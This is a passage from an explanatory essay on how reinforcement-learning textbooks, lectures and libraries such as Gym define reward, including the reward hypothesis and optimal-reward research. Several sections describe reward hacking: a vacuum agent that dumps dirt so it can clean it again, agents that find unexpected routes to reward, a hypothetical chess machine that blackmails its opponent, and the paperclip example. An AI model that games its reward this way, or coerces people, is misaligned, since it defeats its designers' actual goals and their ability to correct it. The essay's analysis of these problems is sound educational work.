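The first edition, published in 1998, taught students a way of posing problems and suggested that it would cover a great many of them. Dating the claim about what reward can express to 1998 wrongly makes it look like a founding assumption of modern reinforcement learning.

### Doubts in the opening chapters

Sutton and Barto invite students to question the framework. In Exercise 3.2 of the 1998 edition, they ask whether reinforcement learning is adequate "to usefully represent all goal-directed learning tasks", and whether the student can think of any clear exceptions. They keep the exercise in the 2018 edition but ask about "the MDP framework". It now appears on page 51, two pages before the reward hypothesis. A slide for teaching the material addresses whether a scalar reward is an adequate notion of a goal, with the answer "maybe not, but it is surprisingly flexible".

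In both editions, Sutton and Barto admit that expressing goals as reward might seem limiting at first, but say it has worked well in practice. They give examples: robots that learn to walk, escape from a maze or collect cans, and programs that play chess or checkers. This success is good evidence that reward is useful, but much weaker evidence that it can express every goal, because researchers tend to choose tasks whose success they can score. None of the examples resembles the case of the office manager who cannot measure collected cans and quiet on a single scale.

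The examples themselves changed slightly. In the 1998 edition, the can-collecting robot earned its reward for each can "collected (and confirmed as empty)", whereas in the 2018 edition it earns +1 for each can collected. Sutton and Barto presumably cut the phrase only to shorten the sentence, but without it the robot could earn the same reward by taking people's full drinks off their desks.

A maze exercise in both editions shows how a reward can fail to match the designer's goal even when the learning algorithm works. The designer gives a robot +1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, and adds up the rewards without discounting. After a while the robot shows no improvement. Sutton and Barto ask, "Have you effectively communicated to the agent what you want it to achieve?"

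The designer has not given the robot a reason to escape quickly. Escaping after ten steps and escaping after ten thousand both give a return of 1, so a robot that always escapes eventually cannot improve its return. If the reward is instead −1 for each step, the returns are −10 and −10,000. Keeping the reward of 1 for escaping and adding a discount factor of 0.9 would also separate the two, with returns of about 0.39 and almost zero.

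### What to achieve, and how

Sutton and Barto give the same main advice about rewards in both editions. The reward should specify what the designer wants, not how to achieve it. A chess program should get reward for winning and not for taking pieces, because otherwise it might learn to take pieces even when doing so loses the game. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy later described this confusion of means with ends.

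This advice assumes that the designer's goal and the agent's reward can differ. Sutton and Barto write that the designer must provide rewards such that "in maximizing them the agent will also achieve our goals." The phrase "defines the goal" must therefore refer to the problem the designer sets, since the designer's own goal exists beforehand and is the standard for judging whether the problem was set well.

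A case study in chapter 16 of the 2018 edition shows that the advice can be hard to follow. In 2016 Reddy, Celani, Sejnowski and Vergassola trained a simulated glider to gain height in rising currents of turbulent air. They first tried the obvious reward, given at the end of each flight and based on the altitude gained, with a large penalty for touching the ground and nothing at other times. The glider failed to learn from this reward when flights were of a realistic length.

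After trying various alternatives, they found that learning went best with a reward that combined the speed and acceleration of the vertical wind at each step. Learning levelled off after a few hundred flights of two and a half simulated minutes each, and the trained glider climbed by spiralling inside the rising column of air. The glider was rewarded for being in rising air, which is a way of gaining altitude, rather than for altitude itself, so by the standard of the chess example the reward was for the means.

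### Rewards as something to design

The second edition of the textbook has a section, 17.4, *Designing Reward Signals*, that the 1998 edition lacked. The section is missing from the contents list of the 2014–2015 draft but appears in the complete draft of March 2018. Sutton and Barto define the task as designing the part of the agent's environment that computes each reward and sends it to the agent. They consider this easy when the goal is to solve a well-defined puzzle or earn a high score in a game, and difficult when the goal is to produce a useful household robot.

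Sutton and Barto describe the usual way of designing a reward as an informal search by trial and error. If the agent learns too slowly or learns the wrong thing, the designer "tweaks the reward signal" and runs the training again. The designer judges the agent's behaviour by the same criteria they are trying to translate into reward. So someone needs a standard of success that is separate from the reward, at least during the search.

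Sutton and Barto then suggest that a computer could run the search for a good reward signal. In applications, they write, the reward signal is "a parameter of the learning algorithm", which an optimizer can adjust by training the agent with each candidate signal and scoring the results against a higher-level objective. They cite experiments by Singh, Lewis and Barto as showing that the best goal for the agent is not always the same as the designer's goal.

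In section 1.3, the reward signal is a defining feature of the problem, and an algorithm is judged by how well it solves that problem. In section 17.4, the reward signal is one of the algorithm's settings, and the higher-level objective defines success. The two descriptions are compatible if "reward" can mean both the final standard of performance and the signal that guides learning towards it. One signal often serves both purposes, as in Watkins's synthesis, but the glider required one quantity for measuring success and another for learning.

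Much of the section concerns sparse reward, which is reward so rare that the agent may wander for a long time without receiving any. Designers are tempted to add rewards for subgoals, and Sutton and Barto warn that this can change the behaviour so much that the agent never achieves the overall goal. They prefer to leave the reward alone and put the designer's guess into the agent's initial estimate of value:

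$$\hat{v}(s, \mathbf{w}) = \mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{x}(s) + v_0(s)$$

Here $v_0(s)$ is the designer's guess at the value of state $s$, $\mathbf{x}(s)$ is a list of numbers describing the state, and $\mathbf{w}$ is a list of weights that learning adjusts. If the weights start at zero, the estimate initially equals the designer's guess, and learning then corrects it using experience.

The can robot shows why this is safer than a bonus. On a floor with no cans, a permanent bonus of 0.3 for each step of searching made searching worth 3, compared with 2 for waiting, and experience would never change that ranking. The designer could instead leave the reward alone and start the robot's estimate for searching at 3. As long as the robot keeps trying both actions, that estimate falls with each failed search until it settles at 1.8, the value of searching once, finding nothing, and then waiting. The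 estimate for waiting settles at 2, so the robot ends up waiting, and the designer's mistaken belief only wastes some of its time.

Another remedy is shaping, a technique that Skinner introduced for training animals. The trainer starts with a reward that the learner can already earn and gradually changes it into the reward for the target task. During most of this training, the agent's reward differs from the one that defines the problem the designer wants it to solve.

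A designer who cannot write down a reward may try to infer one from an expert's behaviour, which researchers call inverse reinforcement learning. Sutton and Barto point out that this cannot give a unique answer, because many different rewards make the same behaviour optimal. In the extreme case, a reward that is the same for every state and action makes all behaviour equally good. For the same reason, watching a trained agent behave perfectly does not reveal which reward it learned from, let alone whether it wants that reward.

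### The Sorcerer's Apprentice

In sections 17.4 and 17.6, Sutton and Barto warn that agents may find "unexpected ways to make their environments deliver reward", and that some of these could be unwelcome or dangerous. They think anyone experienced with reinforcement learning has probably seen this happen. Sometimes the result is welcome because the agent has solved the problem in a new way. At other times, the agent's solution violates a consideration that never occurred to the designer, who may not find out until the agent has finished learning.

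Sutton and Barto trace the problem back through literature and engineering. In Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", the apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water but causes a flood because he does not know enough magic. In 1964 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, illustrated the problem with the story of "The Monkey's Paw", whose magic grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". Sutton and Barto attribute the danger to optimization in general, not just to reinforcement learning.

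Both stories are about badly chosen wishes. The broom carries out its instruction and does not interfere with the spell, so it illustrates reward hacking without tampering. The phrase "unexpected ways to make their environments deliver reward" is broad enough to include a robot that presses its own counter, but Sutton and Barto give no example of that kind in either section. The 2018 edition has far more on choosing the wrong reward than the earlier edition, but it omits the earlier explanation of why an agent should not be able to reward itself.

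Sutton and Barto propose safeguards that come mostly from engineering, including constraints on behaviour, policies that account for risk, and the use of several objective functions at once. These measures are in at least some tension with the hypothesis that a single expected sum can capture every purpose, although one could try to build each of them into a more complicated reward. Sutton and Barto do not discuss the connection. They conclude that ensuring an agent's goal is "attuned to our own remains a challenge", and that careful reward design is essential wherever people cannot vet an agent's actions or easily interrupt it.

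Many students may never have reached section 17.4 of the 2018 edition, which begins on page 469. For a one-semester course, Sutton and Barto recommend covering the first ten chapters in order and adding other material as desired. Those chapters include the statement on page 6 that the reward signal defines the goal, the reward hypothesis on page 53, and a footnote in section 3.2 that points to section 17.4. In 1998, even the shortened selection that Sutton and Barto suggested for broader courses included section 3.2, where they wrote that the agent may not decree its own reward.

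## How did other textbooks, courses and software teach it?

Most writers on reward maximization in the 1990s took the reward as given and explained how to maximize it. The broader claim that reward can express any goal reached a large audience in 2015 through David Silver's lectures at University College London. By 2025, some lecturers were also teaching objections to that claim. Meanwhile, programmers had built Sutton and Barto's boundary between agent and environment into the field's standard software.

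### Rewards, costs and criteria in the 1990s

Martin Puterman's *Markov Decision Processes* (1994), an operations research textbook, describes a decision maker who collects a reward at each step and wants the policy that does best by a chosen criterion. He treats positive rewards as income and negative ones as costs. Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis minimize expected cost in *Neuro-Dynamic Programming* (1996), as control engineers usually do. The two problems differ only in sign. If the can robot's cost is minus its reward, always searching has a cost of −5 and always waiting has a cost of −2, so searching is still best. But the word "cost" suggests a motive less strongly than "reward" does. Few people would suppose that a heating controller wants low costs, whereas "the agent wants reward" sounds natural.

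Leslie Kaelbling, Michael Littman and Andrew Moore surveyed the field for computer scientists in *Reinforcement Learning* (1996). They call its promise "beguiling" because it offers "a way of programming agents by reward and punishment" without specifying how to do the task. They also warn that their use of the word "reinforcement" differs considerably from the psychologists'. In their model, the agent receives the value of each change of state as a single number, and its job is to maximize "some long-run measure of reinforcement".

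The choice of measure matters a great deal, as they show with an agent that must pick one of three routes. The first pays 2 per step from the third step onwards, the second pays 10 per step from the sixth, and the third pays 11 per step from the seventh. An agent with only five steps to live should take the first route, which earns 6 while the others earn nothing. With no time limit and a discount factor of 0.9, the first route is worth 16.2, and the other two are worth

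$$\frac{0.9^5 \times 10}{1 - 0.9} \approx 59.0 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{0.9^6 \times 11}{1 - 0.9} \approx 58.5,$$

so the second is best. By long-run average reward, the third is best. The rewards are identical in all three cases, so they do not settle what the agent should do until somebody decides how to add them up.

The designers of the applications in the survey made similar decisions. Robert Crites and Barto trained a controller for four simulated lifts serving ten floors, and chose to minimize the average squared waiting time. Squaring makes one passenger's wait of 60 seconds count twice as much as two passengers' waits of 30 seconds each, which is a judgement about fairness as well as speed. Another application was a machine that fills food containers. Over a whole shift, the mean weight could not fall below the declared weight, and only a certain percentage of containers could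 be underweight. The designers included the shift's running figures in the state, so that a decision about one container could take account of the containers before it.

Tom Mitchell ended his textbook *Machine Learning* (1997) with a chapter on reinforcement learning. He assumes that a reward function can define the agent's goals, but only to set up the problem, which is much weaker than a hypothesis about everything people mean by a purpose. He is also less strict than Sutton and Barto about where reward comes from, since he allows the function to be built into the robot or known only to an outside teacher.

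### Russell and Norvig's outside judge

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the best-known general textbook of AI, defines success without a reward signal. In *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of the first edition, Russell and Norvig (1995) explain that a rational agent does whatever it expects will maximize its performance measure, a standard that outside observers set. They consider asking the agent how satisfied it is with its performance, but reject the idea because some agents could not answer and others would delude themselves.

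They also say that an agent need not contain its goal. In a footnote, they explain that the goals in their descriptions of agents "simply describe the performance measure by which the agent design will be judged". Their example is a calculator's square-root function, which works perfectly without any knowledge of the standard it meets. They therefore use the goal to define the agent's task without claiming that it motivates the agent. Many students read the book before they reached reinforcement learning.

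*The Vacuum World*, a Lisp program that appears to come from the book's code library, implements this separation. One function gives a cleaning agent its view of the grid, and another computes its score, which the program need not send to the agent. The score is 100 points for each piece of dirt picked up, minus 1 for each step, and minus 1,000 if the agent does not return home. An agent that collects five pieces in 60 steps scores 440 if it ends at home and −560 if it doesn't.

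Russell and Norvig also use the vacuum cleaner to illustrate a badly chosen measure. In a footnote to the first edition, they warn that if the measure is the amount of dirt cleaned up, "some clever agent" will bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up. In the third edition's version of *Intelligent Agents* (2010), they move the warning into the main text, and the agent instead cleans up the dirt, dumps it on the floor and cleans it up again.

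Suppose a floor has two squares and one piece of dirt. Over 1,000 steps, an agent that alternates between dumping the dirt and cleaning it up can pick up dirt 500 times, while one that never dumps it picks it up once. Instead of scoring the dirt picked up, Russell and Norvig propose giving a point for each clean square at each step. The agent that never dumps then scores nearly 2,000, and the one that keeps dumping scores about 1,500. In general, Russell and Norvig advise measuring what one wants in the environment rather than how one thinks the agent should behave, which matches Sutton and Barto's advice about chess.

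If the floor is equally clean on average, even the better measure gives the same total to an agent that cleans adequately all the time and one that cleans energetically but takes long breaks. A designer who prefers one of them has to change the measure. Russell and Norvig compare this to choosing between an economy where everyone lives in moderate poverty and one where some people are rich and others very poor.

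In the third edition, Russell and Norvig also stress that a performance measure evaluates "environment states, not agent states". If success depended on the agent's own opinion, it could achieve perfect rationality by deluding itself. Sutton and Barto gave a similar reason in 1998 for placing the reward source outside the agent. But a performance measure evaluates what happened in the world, whereas a reward signal is only as accurate as the device that computes it, as the can robot's jammed counter showed.

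In the fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Russell and Norvig criticize the approach they had taught for 25 years. They call it the standard model, in which people give a machine a fixed and fully specified objective. This suits chess, which comes with an objective. But a self-driving car has to balance progress against the risk of injury, and one with a strict goal of safety would never leave the garage. Even in chess, a sufficiently capable machine whose sole objective was winning might blackmail its opponent. Researchers can reset a system and correct its objective in the laboratory, but this may not be possible once the system is deployed.

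Russell and Norvig would rather build machines that pursue people's objectives while remaining uncertain what those objectives are. According to Pearson's page for *Artificial Intelligence*, the new edition generalizes the basic definition of an AI system accordingly. But they admit that almost all of the book's technical material still follows the standard model, because almost all research had done so. A student could read the criticism in chapter 1 and then spend most of the course on methods that assume a known objective.

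In the fourth edition, they warn of a practical risk, that a designer might write down the wrong reward function. This could happen even if every human goal could in principle be written as a reward function, so their objection differs from doubts about whether that is possible.

### Silver's slide

Csaba Szepesvári's short textbook *Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning* (2010) begins by describing reinforcement learning as learning to control a system so as to maximize a numerical measure of a long-term objective. Like Puterman, Szepesvári takes the measure as given. Silver's course used this textbook and the 1998 edition of Sutton and Barto. That edition lacks the reward hypothesis, which Silver's students saw on his slides instead.

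In *Lecture 1*, Silver writes that reinforcement learning "is based on the reward hypothesis", which he states in a box headed "Definition": "All goals can be described by the maximisation of expected cumulative reward". Below the box he asks, "Do you agree with this statement?" The recording (Silver, 2015, in *RL Course by David Silver*) went online in May 2015, three years before the second edition of the textbook, and has about 1.5 million views on YouTube.

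Silver's version is shorter and blunter than Sutton's. Sutton wrote that what people *mean* by goals and purposes can be *well thought of* as maximizing reward, and Silver leaves out both qualifications. He also makes the hypothesis a foundation of the subject, though reinforcement learning methods don't depend on it. They need a reward function only for the task at hand, so Q-learning finds the best policy for the can-collecting robot even if some other goal cannot be expressed as a number.

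The question under the box does invite students to disagree, and Silver's next slide gives examples they could use. A robot earns positive reward for walking forward and negative reward for falling over. A power station's controller earns positive reward for producing power and negative reward for exceeding safety thresholds. The slide gives the signs of these rewards but not their sizes, which are the difficult part. If each unit of power adds 1 and each breach subtracts 50, a controller that gains 60 units by causing one breach comes out ahead, so whoever picks the two numbers decides how much power justifies a breach.

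Other lecturers reused Silver's material. At Stanford, Brunskill (2018), in *CS234*, credits his slides as the basis for the third part of her opening lecture, and *Lecture 1* of her 2022 course still used some of them, or modified versions. At the University of Pisa, Bacciu, in *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning*, describes much of his course as heavily based on Silver's. At Berkeley, Sergey Levine's CS285 teaches students to maximize the expected sum of rewards, and a 2022 lecture at KTH in Stockholm, *Reinforcement Learning*, draws on Levine's slides.

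The University of Alberta, where Sutton teaches, offers a Coursera course that includes a guest video by Littman about the reward hypothesis. Littman has been suggested as an originator of the hypothesis, and he also co-wrote the 1996 survey, which does not include it.

### The agent's goal, in the agent's voice

Several introductions describe maximizing reward as the agent's own goal. In *Spinning Up*, OpenAI's 2018 tutorial for newcomers, the agent's goal is to maximize its cumulative reward. In the reinforcement learning chapter of their textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents*, David Poole and Alan Mackworth write that the agent must decide what to do "given its goal of maximizing accumulated reward". They open the chapter with a quotation from *Reward is enough*, a 2021 paper by Silver, Sutton and two colleagues that extends the idea into a theory of intelligence.

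In *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning*, a draft chapter for students of cognitive science, Gureckis writes that the agent's goal is to learn to act in a way that earns higher rewards, and compares reward to grades. The comparison explains how evaluative feedback differs from correction, but it suggests too much about motive. A student who works to raise a grade average knows and cares about the grades, while the can-collecting robot may have no representation of its reward. As with Sutton and Barto's phrase "sole objective", a beginner can easily move from the claim that reward defines the task to the claim that reward is what motivates the agent.

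Gureckis also writes that designers must find rewards that encourage the system to do what the designers want. The chapter therefore describes both the designer's goal and the agent's. *Foundations of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2019 programming textbook, makes a similar pairing. Its chapter on reward design, O'Reilly's *Rewards*, says that "Reward signals define the objective that an agent should maximize", and also covers why good signals are hard to design and how agents may exploit them.

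One reader's online notes on Russell and Norvig's chapter, *Russell Norvig Chapter 02*, say instead that machines have no desires or preferences of their own, that the designer supplies the performance measure, and that a machine may or may not represent that measure explicitly. This is a safer starting point for a beginner, although it leaves open what a highly capable trained system might come to represent or pursue.

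### Who teaches the objections?

By 2025, a student at the University of Edinburgh could learn both the hypothesis and its limits in one lecture. The first half of the course follows Sutton and Barto, according to its introduction, *Reinforcement Learning*. In a lecture of the same title on 7 March, David Abel and Michael Herrmann quoted Sutton's hypothesis and then asked what a task is. They offered three answers: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. "Reach the goal in less than 10 steps in expectation" is a task of the first kind, because every policy that meets this condition is acceptable.

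The lecturers then showed that some tasks of each kind cannot be expressed by a reward that depends only on the current state and action. One example is "always go in the same direction", where the agent may choose any direction but has to keep to it. Citing work by Bowling and colleagues, they also listed five conditions on preferences under which reward does suffice. They therefore replaced Silver's yes-or-no question with the more precise question of which goals can be expressed by which kind of reward.

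Kevin Murphy takes a similar view in the December 2025 version of his overview, *Reinforcement Learning*. He adds that reward functions will generally have to depend on more than the latest step. In the video game Minecraft, for example, a single frame does not show whether an agent has sheared a sheep to obtain wool. MineCLIP, a reward model for the game trained on videos paired with text, therefore scores the last several frames against a written goal. Murphy also warns about reward hacking, using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an agent that turns the whole world into a paper clip factory.

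A 2025 lecture at McGill University, *Reward is Enough*, is more favourable. Its slides call rewards "a flexible representation of goals", with examples such as hunger for an animal, wins for a Go program and cleanliness for a kitchen robot. The last slide asks whether finding the right reward function is very hard and says that under certain circumstances it is "surprisingly easy", citing research by Abel and colleagues. That research supports both lectures, since it found that some tasks have no suitable reward, but that when one exists in a small, fully known environment, an algorithm can find it efficiently.

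In his lecture *Reward Engineering* at Southern Methodist University in Texas, Hahsler tells students to "remember" the reward hypothesis and spends the rest of the lecture on what can go wrong. He asks how well a reward signal frames the goal, and lists problems such as loopholes in the reward and engineered rewards that override the true objective. He teaches that rewards are difficult to write, but accepts that a suitable one exists for any goal. Abel and Herrmann also question whether such a reward always exists.

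Both lectures include a remedy for one common mistake. Abel and Herrmann describe a chess program that earns an extra 0.1 for capturing a pawn, 0.2 for a bishop and 0.5 for a queen. These "breadcrumbs" speed up learning but can change which behaviour is best, as Sutton and Barto had warned. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell showed how to add such hints safely. The designer gives each state $s$ a potential $\phi(s)$, an estimate of how promising it is, and adds only the discounted change in potential to the reward:

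$$r' = r + \gamma \phi(s') - \phi(s)$$

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, and the potential is 0.5 while the program is a queen ahead and 0 otherwise, including after the game. Capturing the queen earns a bonus of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If the program stays ahead for one more step, it gets 0.45 − 0.5 = −0.05, and if the game then ends, it gets −0.5. Discounted back to the moment of capture, the total is 0.45 − 0.045 − 0.405 = 0. The program is rewarded early for the capture, but the later penalties cancel the bonus, so only the result of the game counts. Eric Wiewiora later proved that this method is equivalent to adjusting the learner's initial value estimates, which is the remedy Sutton and Barto prefer.

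### The wording compared

| Text or course | Year | How it introduces the goal | Hedge or objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puterman | 1994 | Do best by a chosen criterion, such as total expected reward | Covers several criteria |
| Russell and Norvig, first edition | 1995 | Maximize a performance measure set by outside observers | "you often get what you ask for" |
| Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis | 1996 | Minimize expected cost | Takes the cost as given |
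| Kaelbling, Littman and Moore | 1996 | Maximize "some long-run measure of reinforcement" | The best action depends on the measure |
| Mitchell | 1997 | A reward function can define the agent's goals | Presented as an assumption |
| Szepesvári | 2010 | Maximize a numerical measure of a long-term objective | Takes the measure as given |
| Silver | 2015 | "All goals can be described" by maximizing expected cumulative reward | "Do you agree with this statement?" |
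| *Spinning Up* | 2018 | The agent's goal is to maximize cumulative reward | None in the definition |
| O'Reilly | 2019 | "Reward signals define the objective" | Reward design is difficult |
| *Artificial Intelligence*, fourth edition | 2020 | Pursue human objectives that the machine does not fully know | Rejects fixed, fully known objectives for the long run |
| Abel and Herrmann, *Reinforcement Learning* | 2025 | Sutton's hypothesis, quoted | Some tasks cannot be expressed by a simple reward |
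| McGill, *Reward is Enough* | 2025 | Rewards are "a flexible representation of goals" | Asks whether the right rewards are hard to find |
| Murphy, *Reinforcement Learning* | 2025 | Maximize the sum of expected rewards | The hypothesis depends on the meaning of "goals" |
| Hahsler | Undated | "All goals and purposes can be modeled" as maximizing reward | Reward hacking and other design problems |

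A handful of prominent texts in English can show that teachers used a particular wording by a particular date and that some of them taught objections, but not what proportion of the field did either. Slides also leave out most of what happens in a lecture. Silver's question may have led to a long argument in some classes, and lecturers whose slides contain no objections may have raised several aloud.

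The texts are also not independent of one another. Brunskill and Bacciu drew on Silver, and the Edinburgh course drew on Sutton and Barto. Littman co-wrote the 1996 survey and, with Abel, the research on the limits of reward. Doina Precup, who co-wrote *Reward is enough*, also worked on that research. The agreement among these courses is therefore weak evidence that many people reached the same view separately, and better evidence that a fairly small group shaped the teaching and that members of that group raised some of the main objections.

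### The convention in software

A student who has never read a definition of reward still meets one on writing a first program. In 2016 OpenAI released Gym, a collection of practice problems with a common programming interface. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, describe Gym as having become the de facto standard, and their own library is its maintained successor. In both, a program passes an action to the environment's `step` function, which returns an observation and a reward. A minimal version of the can robot's office would look like this:

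```python
def step(self, action):
    chance = 0.5 if action == "search" else 0.2
    reward = 1 if random.random() < chance else 0
    return "office", reward, False, False, {}
```

The second line sets the chance of getting a can, and the third turns the result into a reward. The last line returns the observation, the reward, two flags for whether the episode is over, and an empty slot for extra information. The rule that gives +1 for a can is part of the environment's code, so the robot can affect its reward only by choosing an action. The function implements Sutton and Barto's boundary, which is still a convention because a programmer can easily edit the third line or wrap the environment in code that alters the reward before the learner receives it.

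In *OpenAI Gym*, Brockman, Cheung and colleagues (2016) use "task" and "environment" almost interchangeably, and describe the library as a collection of tasks "called *environments*". They give each environment a version number and promise to raise it whenever the environment changes, because results from before and after would not be comparable. A new reward rule therefore means a new version of the task. This restricts researchers in a similar way to how Sutton and Barto restricted the agent in 1998, when they required that it be unable to alter the reward function.

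In Gymnasium's standard interface, one call to `step` calculates both what happens next and how good the designer judges it to be. Towers and colleagues also provide an alternative interface with a separate function for each. This is closer to the mathematics, where the reward function "is used to define the agent's task". Separate functions make it easier to see that two designers could agree completely about how an office works and still disagree about what a robot should do there.

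Along with the reward, the environment returns flags for how an episode ended, and setting the wrong flag can change what the agent should learn even if the reward stays the same. Towers and colleagues distinguish termination, when an episode ends because of what has happened, from truncation, when time runs out. Suppose a racing car can finish its last lap recklessly for a reward of 10, but would crash just after the line. It can also finish safely for a reward of 8, in a position from which it could expect another 20. If the finish is a termination, the reckless lap is better, 10 against 8. If it is a truncation and the discount factor is 0.9, the learner also counts the reward it could have expected after the finish, so the safe lap is better, with 8 + 0.9 × 20 = 26 against 10.

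Libraries also differ in where the discount factor is set. In DeepMind's *dm_control* (2020), each step returns a discount along with the reward, so the environment supplies both numbers that define the return. Gym's `step` function returns no discount, and the person who configures the learning algorithm normally chooses one. Part of the learner's task is then defined on the agent's side of the interface.

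The two libraries' sample programs also differ in what they give the agent. The *dm_control* example passes it everything the environment returns, including the reward. In Gym's example, the environment returns the reward, but the program passes only the observation to the agent. Brockman and colleagues deliberately left this choice to users by providing no standard agent. Users could either give the agent its reward at every step or let the learning algorithm collect the rewards separately and use them later to update the agent. With the second arrangement, a program can train a can-collecting robot on thousands of rewards without ever giving the robot's policy a reward as input.

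## Does reward come from the environment, the designer or the agent?

In Gym, the reward comes from the environment because a programmer wrote the reward rule there. Nobody writes such a rule for an animal, and a bird that finds a worm receives no reward signal from the forest. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) observed that reinforcement learning theory is "completely insensitive to the source of rewards". They considered this a strength, because the same algorithms work whatever produces the reward, but also a weakness, because the theory cannot explain why an animal finds one thing rewarding and not another. Barto's own textbook had done much to establish this framework.

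### A reward function judged by its results

Singh and colleagues looked to evolution for an answer. Natural selection favours animals that leave offspring, but an animal learns from food, pain and warmth, not from a count of its descendants. They therefore used two functions. A fitness function scores the agent's whole life from the outside, and the agent need not receive that score. A reward function supplies the numbers from which the agent learns. The best reward function is the one whose learner achieves the highest fitness on average. A longer 2010 paper by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, writes this as

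$$r_A^* = \arg\max_{r_A \in \mathcal{R}_A} \; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P(\mathcal{E})}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r_A),\, E \rangle} \left[ F(h) \right]$$

The optimal-reward problem starts with a particular learning agent $A$ and the set $\mathcal{R}_A$ of reward functions it could use. To test a candidate $r_A$, the researcher draws an environment $E$ at random, lets the agent learn there from $r_A$ for its whole lifetime, and calculates the fitness $F(h)$ of the resulting history $h$. The solution is the candidate with the highest average fitness.

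Suppose the can robot's fitness is the number of cans it has collected by evening. One candidate reward function gives it +1 per can. Another also gives it a small reward for entering rooms it has not visited lately. If the robot collects more cans with the second reward function, then the second is better, even though it also rewards something other than collecting cans.

The set of candidate rewards includes one that copies fitness, so the best candidate can't do worse than that copy. The experiments tested whether any other candidate does better, and by how much.

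### Food, water and boxes

Singh and colleagues simulated a world of 36 squares, with walls separating four rooms. In their first experiment, food stayed in one corner and water in another throughout the agent's life, but the corners varied from one life to the next. The agent gained one point of fitness each time it ate. Drinking earned no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and after a drink it became thirsty again with probability 0.1 at each step. It learned by Watkins's Q-learning over a life of 75,000 steps.

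The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. This one produced the highest fitness:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The top row matters most, because the agent is hungry at almost every step. In that row, thirst lowers the reward by a further 0.04, although the fitness function ignores thirst. Every reward function that beat the best copy of fitness penalized thirst in this way. The size of the penalty also mattered. Some reward functions favored not being thirsty so strongly that the agent drank plenty and ate too little.

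In the second experiment, the food was in two boxes, and the agent had to open a box and eat at the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, no food appeared during the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so nothing the agent did then could raise its fitness. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions. The best one gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half-open and −0.05 otherwise, which made opening boxes worthwhile in itself. The agent practised opening boxes during the first half of its life and began eating at a steady rate as soon as food appeared. An agent with the best reward function that copied fitness still had to learn at that point that opening boxes led to food.

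Psychologists call behaviour intrinsically motivated when an animal does something because it is interesting or enjoyable, and extrinsically motivated when it acts for a specific outcome. In 1950 Harry Harlow reported that rhesus monkeys would work at mechanical puzzles for hours without food or another prize. Singh and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of motivation differ only in degree. Eating contributes to fitness more directly than playing with boxes does, but evolution could make both rewarding from birth.

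These experiments show that such rewards can be useful, but not how often evolution has produced them. The researchers chose which features the reward could depend on, so their search could find a reward for opening boxes only because those features included the state of the boxes. They also chose the rate at which boxes closed so that an agent would do better by running between the two boxes than by waiting at one.

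### Why a limited learner can do better with a different goal

An experiment in the 2010 paper shows a larger effect. A simulated bird lives in a small grid of three dead-end corridors, one of which has a worm at the end. When the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird cannot see a worm until it reaches the same square. It plans using a model learned from experience, but the model treats the bird's current observation as the complete state. The bird therefore cannot track which corridors it has just checked, and it expects worms where it has eaten them before.

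When the bird received reward only for eating, it usually got stuck and ate about one worm in 10,000 steps. A bird that moved at random ate about 61. With the best reward function Singh and colleagues found, the bird ate about 409. This function gave a small weight to eating and a much larger one to actions the bird had not recently taken in its current square, so the bird kept searching the corridors systematically.

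A bird with a good memory would not need this bonus. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) compared a bird that had the bonus with one that kept track of the corridors it had checked, in a longer run of the same task. The first ate about 0.075 worms per step and the second about 0.115. The bonus made up for much of the missing memory, but improving the agent's memory worked better.

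They also tested a bird that could see the worm but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. With no planning, it moved at random whatever its reward. When it could plan eight steps ahead, enough to reach a worm from anywhere in the grid, no reward worked better than one for worms alone. At depths in between, the bonus helped greatly, sometimes at least as much as two more steps of planning. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would never benefit from a goal different from its designer's.

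None of this undermines the task-definition claim. The number of worms eaten is still the right way to score the bird, but it can be a poor learning signal for a bird with limited abilities.

### Reward as the task and reward as guidance

Jonathan Sorg developed this distinction in the doctoral thesis *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011). In standard practice, Sorg writes, a single reward function both evaluates the agent and guides its behaviour. Sorg uses two functions instead: the designer's reward function evaluates the agent, and the agent's own reward function guides its behaviour. In the optimal-reward problem, the designer's expected return then replaces fitness, and the designer looks for the agent's reward function that maximises this return.

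One of Sorg's experiments shows how much the two functions can differ. An agent can eat worms, which are worth 0.04 each to the designer, or fish, which are worth 1. Eating worms is easy to learn because the agent can stay in one place. To eat a fish, the agent has to pick up a worm, carry it around several barriers without eating it, and use it as bait. It then has to go back for another worm.

Sorg kept the designer's values fixed and varied the length of the agent's life. For lives of roughly 12,000 to 25,000 steps, the best reward function rewarded eating worms and penalized eating fish. The agent could have learned to fish in that time, but would have had too little time left to make the effort worthwhile. From 26,000 steps, the best function rewarded eating fish and penalized eating worms, which stopped the agent from eating its bait. Agents that learned from the designer's own values,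 with the best constant added to every reward, did well by fishing only when their lives were at least about 40,000 steps long.

Someone who read only the reward function for an agent that lives 20,000 steps would therefore wrongly conclude that its designer preferred worms to fish. An agent's reward does not always show what its designer wants.

The method takes a lot of computation because the designer must train the agent many times to compare candidates. Sorg found the best functions in this experiment by brute-force search. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (2010), Sorg, Lewis and Singh developed an alternative that gradually improves the agent's reward function while the agent is running. Both approaches require the designer to state the real objective, so neither helps when nobody can write that objective down.

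### The bicycle that went in circles

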